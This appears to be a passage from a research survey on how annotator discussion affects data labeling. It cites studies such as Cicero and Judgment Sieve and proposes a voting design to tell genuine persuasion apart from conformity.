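Discussion gives annotators reasons they can accept or reject. In *Cicero* (2018), crowdworkers argued about difficult items in live, multi-turn conversations. On a word-association task, individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The task had correct answers, so this is good evidence that the arguments corrected mistakes and did not merely create agreement. A similar rise in agreement about toxicity would be harder to interpret, because the more confident person could have persuaded the other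 without being right.

Annotators can also write the rules themselves through discussion. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three discussed items they had judged differently and proposed guidelines for later annotators. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for judging toxicity and six to the instructions for judging word similarity. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), which studied the labeling of language hostile to autistic people, reports that working together helped annotators understand each other's perspectives. Such rules may come closer to the views of the people who discussed them, but annotators who join later still have to follow a standard that others wrote.

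A private vote after the discussion would show whether annotators still hold the view they expressed in front of others. Researchers should also hold a private vote beforehand and have a comparison group vote twice without discussing the items. If the discussion group changes its votes more often than the comparison group, and mostly towards the view with the better arguments rather than the one with more supporters, this would be evidence of persuasion. For toxicity, someone would first have to judge which arguments were better, ideally without knowing how the annotators voted.
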